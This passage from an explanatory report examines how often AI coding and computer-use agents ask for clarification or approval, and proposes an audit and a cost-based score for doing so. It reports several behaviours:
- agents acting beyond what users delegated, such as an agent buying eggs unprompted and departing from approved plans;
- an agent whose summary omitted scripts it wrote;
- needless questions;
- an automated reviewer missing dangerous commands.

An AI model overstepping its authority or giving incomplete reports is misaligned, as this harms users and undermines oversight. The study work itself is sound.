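| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

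There is a clear improvement from the first row to the last, though the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. However, a person could answer about 220 of the short prompts in an hour but only 108 of the most effective ones, so the better prompts are practical only if there are fewer of them.

The opposing argument is that every small check gives someone another chance to notice a mistake. Suppose the agent is working in the wrong database and the manager has a 5% chance of noticing at each prompt. If those chances were independent, she would have about a 40% chance of noticing within ten prompts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But they are unlikely to be independent, because someone who misreads the first prompt will probably misread the next nine in the same way. The first batch may also do damage before she notices.

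Small checks are more valuable to people who read them. Anthropic concedes that automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that constantly asking for confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but points out that the automated reviewer still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent evidence that it protects against malicious instructions, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

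Approving a plan also can't replace every later check, because the agent may depart from the plan or discover something the plan didn't cover. On balance, the evidence supports dropping prompts for routine, reversible actions and keeping a few for actions that could do serious or permanent harm. Those prompts need to give the person enough information and time to judge the result.

For the mailing task, the manager could approve the plan, let the automated reviewer handle routine steps, and set an "ask" rule for the archive command. According to Anthropic's documentation, "ask" rules apply before the automated reviewer, so the reviewer can't answer for her. If the agent submits the whole list in one command, she gets one prompt instead of 30. The prompt should give the database name and the number of customers. She could tell from "Archive 3,610 customers in Mail B" that the agent had chosen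 the wrong database, but not from "Run archive command?"

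## Checking in use whether an agent asks too little or too much

The manager may catch one mistake with a well-worded prompt, but she needs evidence from many tasks to judge whether the agent usually asks when it should. Counts of questions, interruptions and complaints are easy to collect, but they leave out the gaps that nobody noticed, so someone also has to examine finished work.

### How often agents stop and users interrupt

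Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted Claude more on complex tasks, but their interruptions rose more slowly than Claude's questions.

Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for both kinds of stop. These were the most common:

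| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
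| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were explicitly about a vague request. A choice between approaches can also settle what the user wants, so clarifying questions could make up from 13% to 48% of the stops, depending on how many of those choices were about preferences rather than technique.

More experienced users relied more on automatic approval but also interrupted Claude more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. New users interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does between one user message and the next), and experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic attributes both changes to experienced users watching for trouble instead of approving each step. That is plausible, but experienced users may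 also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The approval figures date from before Anthropic made automated review the default.

The study's main limitation is that it can't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments. Suppose ten of 100 tasks have a gap in their instructions. An agent that asks about those ten asks as often as one that asks about ten clear tasks and guesses at the gaps. A wrong guess that nobody notices causes neither a question nor an interruption, so it doesn't appear in the data. Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude plans before it acts, may affect how often it stops.

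An independent dataset is less favourable. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns and users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2%, whereas in Anthropic's data Claude asked more often than users interrupted. Some of the difference may come from the counting, since Baumann and colleagues appear to count only questions asked through Claude's special question tool, not those in ordinary text. Their users were also early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging software.

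Users in these sessions pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. That figure doesn't measure missed questions either. In one session, the user asked the agent to update a README file, and it began running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The request had been clear, so the agent had no reason to ask.

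The timing of interruptions may be more informative than their number. Presenting a finished plan made up 0.1% of all the agent's tool calls but was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Many users apparently step in just before the agent acts on its plan, when a correction takes the least effort.

### What complaints can and can't show

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) searched 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities for cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. A language model found 6,623 such failures and sorted them into 23 categories. In 4.2% of the failures the agent took a consequential step without asking, and in 1.2% it asked needlessly.

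Each percentage is a share of complaints, so we can't conclude that agents fail to ask in 4.2% of tasks, or that under-asking is three or four times as common as over-asking. A rate of under-asking would be the number of missed questions divided by the number of times an agent needed to ask, and Reddit posts don't contain the second figure.

People also report some failures more readily than others. Suppose 1,000 users each experience one unauthorised deletion and ten needless questions. If they post on Reddit about one deletion in ten but only one needless question in 1,000, they will post 100 complaints about deletions and ten about questions, even though the needless questions were ten times as common.

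Mittal and colleagues checked for this kind of distortion by surveying 73 experienced users, who read descriptions of five categories of failure and said which ones they had experienced. The categories' ranking on Reddit had almost no correlation with their ranking by users' experience (0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1).

Asking people what has gone wrong didn't work well either. Before seeing any descriptions, only 36 of the 73 participants recalled a specific failure, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 categories. After reading the descriptions, participants between them reported having experienced all 23. A manager who wants to know whether her colleagues' agents ask too little should therefore show her colleagues concrete examples.

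Collections of serious incidents have a similar bias. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 publicly documented incidents, and in 261 of them the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In one, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The researchers caution that their counts reflect which incidents people reported, not how common each failure is in use.

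The survey participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). Acting without asking was among the serious, hard-to-notice failures. Needless asking scored only 1.93 out of 5 for seriousness.

These ratings measure what people expected to notice rather than what they noticed, and only 14 to 17 people rated each category. Participants who had experienced a failure also rated it as less serious and generally easier to notice. But the pattern makes sense for questions, because users see a needless question but may not see a silent guess. If the pattern holds, a company that relies on user feedback will probably correct over-asking sooner than under-asking.

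### Regret after a successful task

A task can succeed and still leave the user wishing the agent had asked. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this delegation regret. They had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw and rate each one from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
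| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend an internship | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students said the missing confirmation step was the riskiest part of the email task. They were much less concerned about the assignment check, although the researchers considered it the task with the highest stakes. In the assignment check, the agent only identified the right file and the student could check the answer before acting on it, whereas the email reached another person and the student couldn't take it back.

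The email result is not a clear case of overreach, because the task told the students to have the agent draft and send the message. One student acknowledged asking for the email to be sent but still thought "there should exist a guardrail". The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the regret may have been about the message's quality. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, and the study tested only one agent, in a version that sent emails without a preview.

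Even so, a company that only asks users whether the task succeeded would miss this problem. It should also ask whether they would have wanted the agent to check with them first, and about which step. Their answers are evidence of what they want, but not of how carefully they would read the agent's prompts.

### An audit of finished tasks

To find the gaps that users didn't notice, a company has to examine the work itself. The following procedure combines methods that researchers have used separately. The argument for combining them is based on reasoning, not on an experiment.

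Reviewers should check a random sample of finished tasks, including tasks that nobody complained about. Irreversible actions need a separate review because a random sample will contain very few of them. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agent actions taken through its API were irreversible, so a sample of 200 actions would include only one or two.

**2. List the assumptions the agent made.** The reviewer compares the request with the action log and writes down every detail the agent supplied itself. For the mailing task, the list might include which database to use, the cut-off date and how to treat refunds.

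The agent's own summary isn't enough for this. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes an agent that wrote two scripts to test a database connection. It reported the testing but didn't identify the scripts or explain what each did. Plans aren't a reliable substitute for the log either. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) often treated the agent's plan as a faithful record of its work and checked the rest by skimming. Of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found on Reddit, 11.5% were cases where the agent departed from the expected course of work, including plans the user had accepted.

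**3. Mark which assumptions needed a question.** An assumption needed one if it meets three conditions:

- A different answer would have changed the result. The CONTRA method applies this test to questions before an agent asks them, and a reviewer can apply it afterwards.
- The agent couldn't have found the answer itself.
- The expected loss from guessing was greater than the cost of asking.

Reviewers should judge each assumption by what the agent could have known at the time. If the agent chose between two live databases at random and picked the right one, it still should have asked. Ideally, two people mark the assumptions separately, without knowing how the task turned out. They should also mark as needless any question the agent asked that fails these conditions.

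**4. Rerun clear tasks with details removed.** Reviewers can overlook the same gaps as the agent, so the company also needs some tasks with known gaps. As the benchmark designers did, it can take its own complete tasks, remove an essential detail from each, and run both versions on a copy of the system. A question about the complete version is probably unnecessary. If the agent guesses the removed detail, it has missed a gap, unless the detail is available elsewhere in the system.

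Reruns also save time. If one task in five has a real gap, reviewers have to read about 200 logs to find 40 gaps, which takes 50 hours at 15 minutes each. Forty shortened tasks provide the same number of known gaps. But the company chose those gaps, so it can learn how often gaps occur in its ordinary work only from the random sample.

### Including costs in the score

Suppose the audit covers 200 tasks with 40 real gaps, no more than one per task. Agent A asks 30 questions and catches 18 of the gaps. Agent B asks 80 questions and catches 36. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, favours B:

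| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 18 ÷ 30 = 60% | 36 ÷ 80 = 45% |
| Recall | 18 ÷ 40 = 45% | 36 ÷ 40 = 90% |
| F1 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

To find out which agent is better for the company, the auditor also needs to know how much questions and mistakes cost:

Total cost = questions asked × cost per question + losses from missed gaps

If each question takes five minutes of someone's time, the totals in minutes depend heavily on how much damage a missed gap causes. The table also includes two simple strategies for comparison.

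| | F1 | Total if a miss costs 100 | Total if a miss costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.51 | 150 + 2,200 = 2,350 | 150 + 110 = 260 |
| Agent B | 0.60 | 400 + 400 = 800 | 400 + 20 = 420 |
| Ask one question in every task | 0.33 | 1,000 + 0 = 1,000 | 1,000 + 0 = 1,000 |
| Never ask | 0 | 0 + 4,000 = 4,000 | 0 + 200 = 200 |

B takes far less total time than A when each missed gap adds 100 minutes, but A takes less when each adds five. B asks 50 more questions than A and catches 18 more gaps. The extra questions take 250 minutes, or about 14 minutes for each additional gap caught, so B is the better choice if a missed gap adds more than that on average.

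The two simple strategies show how misleading F1 can be. Asking one question in every task has a lower F1 than agent A, but loses less than half as much time when each mistake takes up a lot of it. Never asking has the lowest possible F1, but loses the least time when a miss takes up only five minutes. A miss then does no more harm than a question, so none of the 40 gaps would meet the audit's third condition. Reviewers therefore have to mark the assumptions again if the time lost to a miss or a question changes.

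The average time lost per miss can also hide the most important difference between two agents, which is how serious their misses are. Suppose five of the 40 gaps involve permanent deletions, so missing one loses 500 minutes, while missing any of the other 35 loses five minutes. If A catches all five serious gaps, its total is still 260 minutes. If the four gaps that B misses are all serious, its total is 400 + 4 × 500, or 2,400 minutes, though neither agent's F1 has changed.

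A useful score therefore has to include the burden of answering questions and the likely loss from each missed gap. Three rough levels, such as five minutes, an hour and a full day, would be enough for the auditor to separate a misplaced file from a deleted database. If doubling or halving her estimates doesn't change the ranking of the agents, she doesn't need to refine the estimates.

The number of gaps limits how precise the result can be. With 40 gaps, a 95% confidence interval for A's recall runs from about 31% to 60%, and for B's from about 77% to 96%. Forty gaps are enough to conclude that B notices more than A, but not to distinguish two agents with recalls of 45% and 50%. The figures for serious gaps will be much less certain because there are fewer such gaps, so the company should plant more of them in its reruns.

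The manager can also use the list of missed and needless questions to decide what to change. If the mailing agent keeps guessing how to treat wholesale buyers, she can add a rule or an escalation condition for them. If it keeps asking whether refunded purchases count, she can put the answer in the brief. A model update can change which details the agent infers correctly, so she should rerun the same tasks after each update to keep the results comparable.
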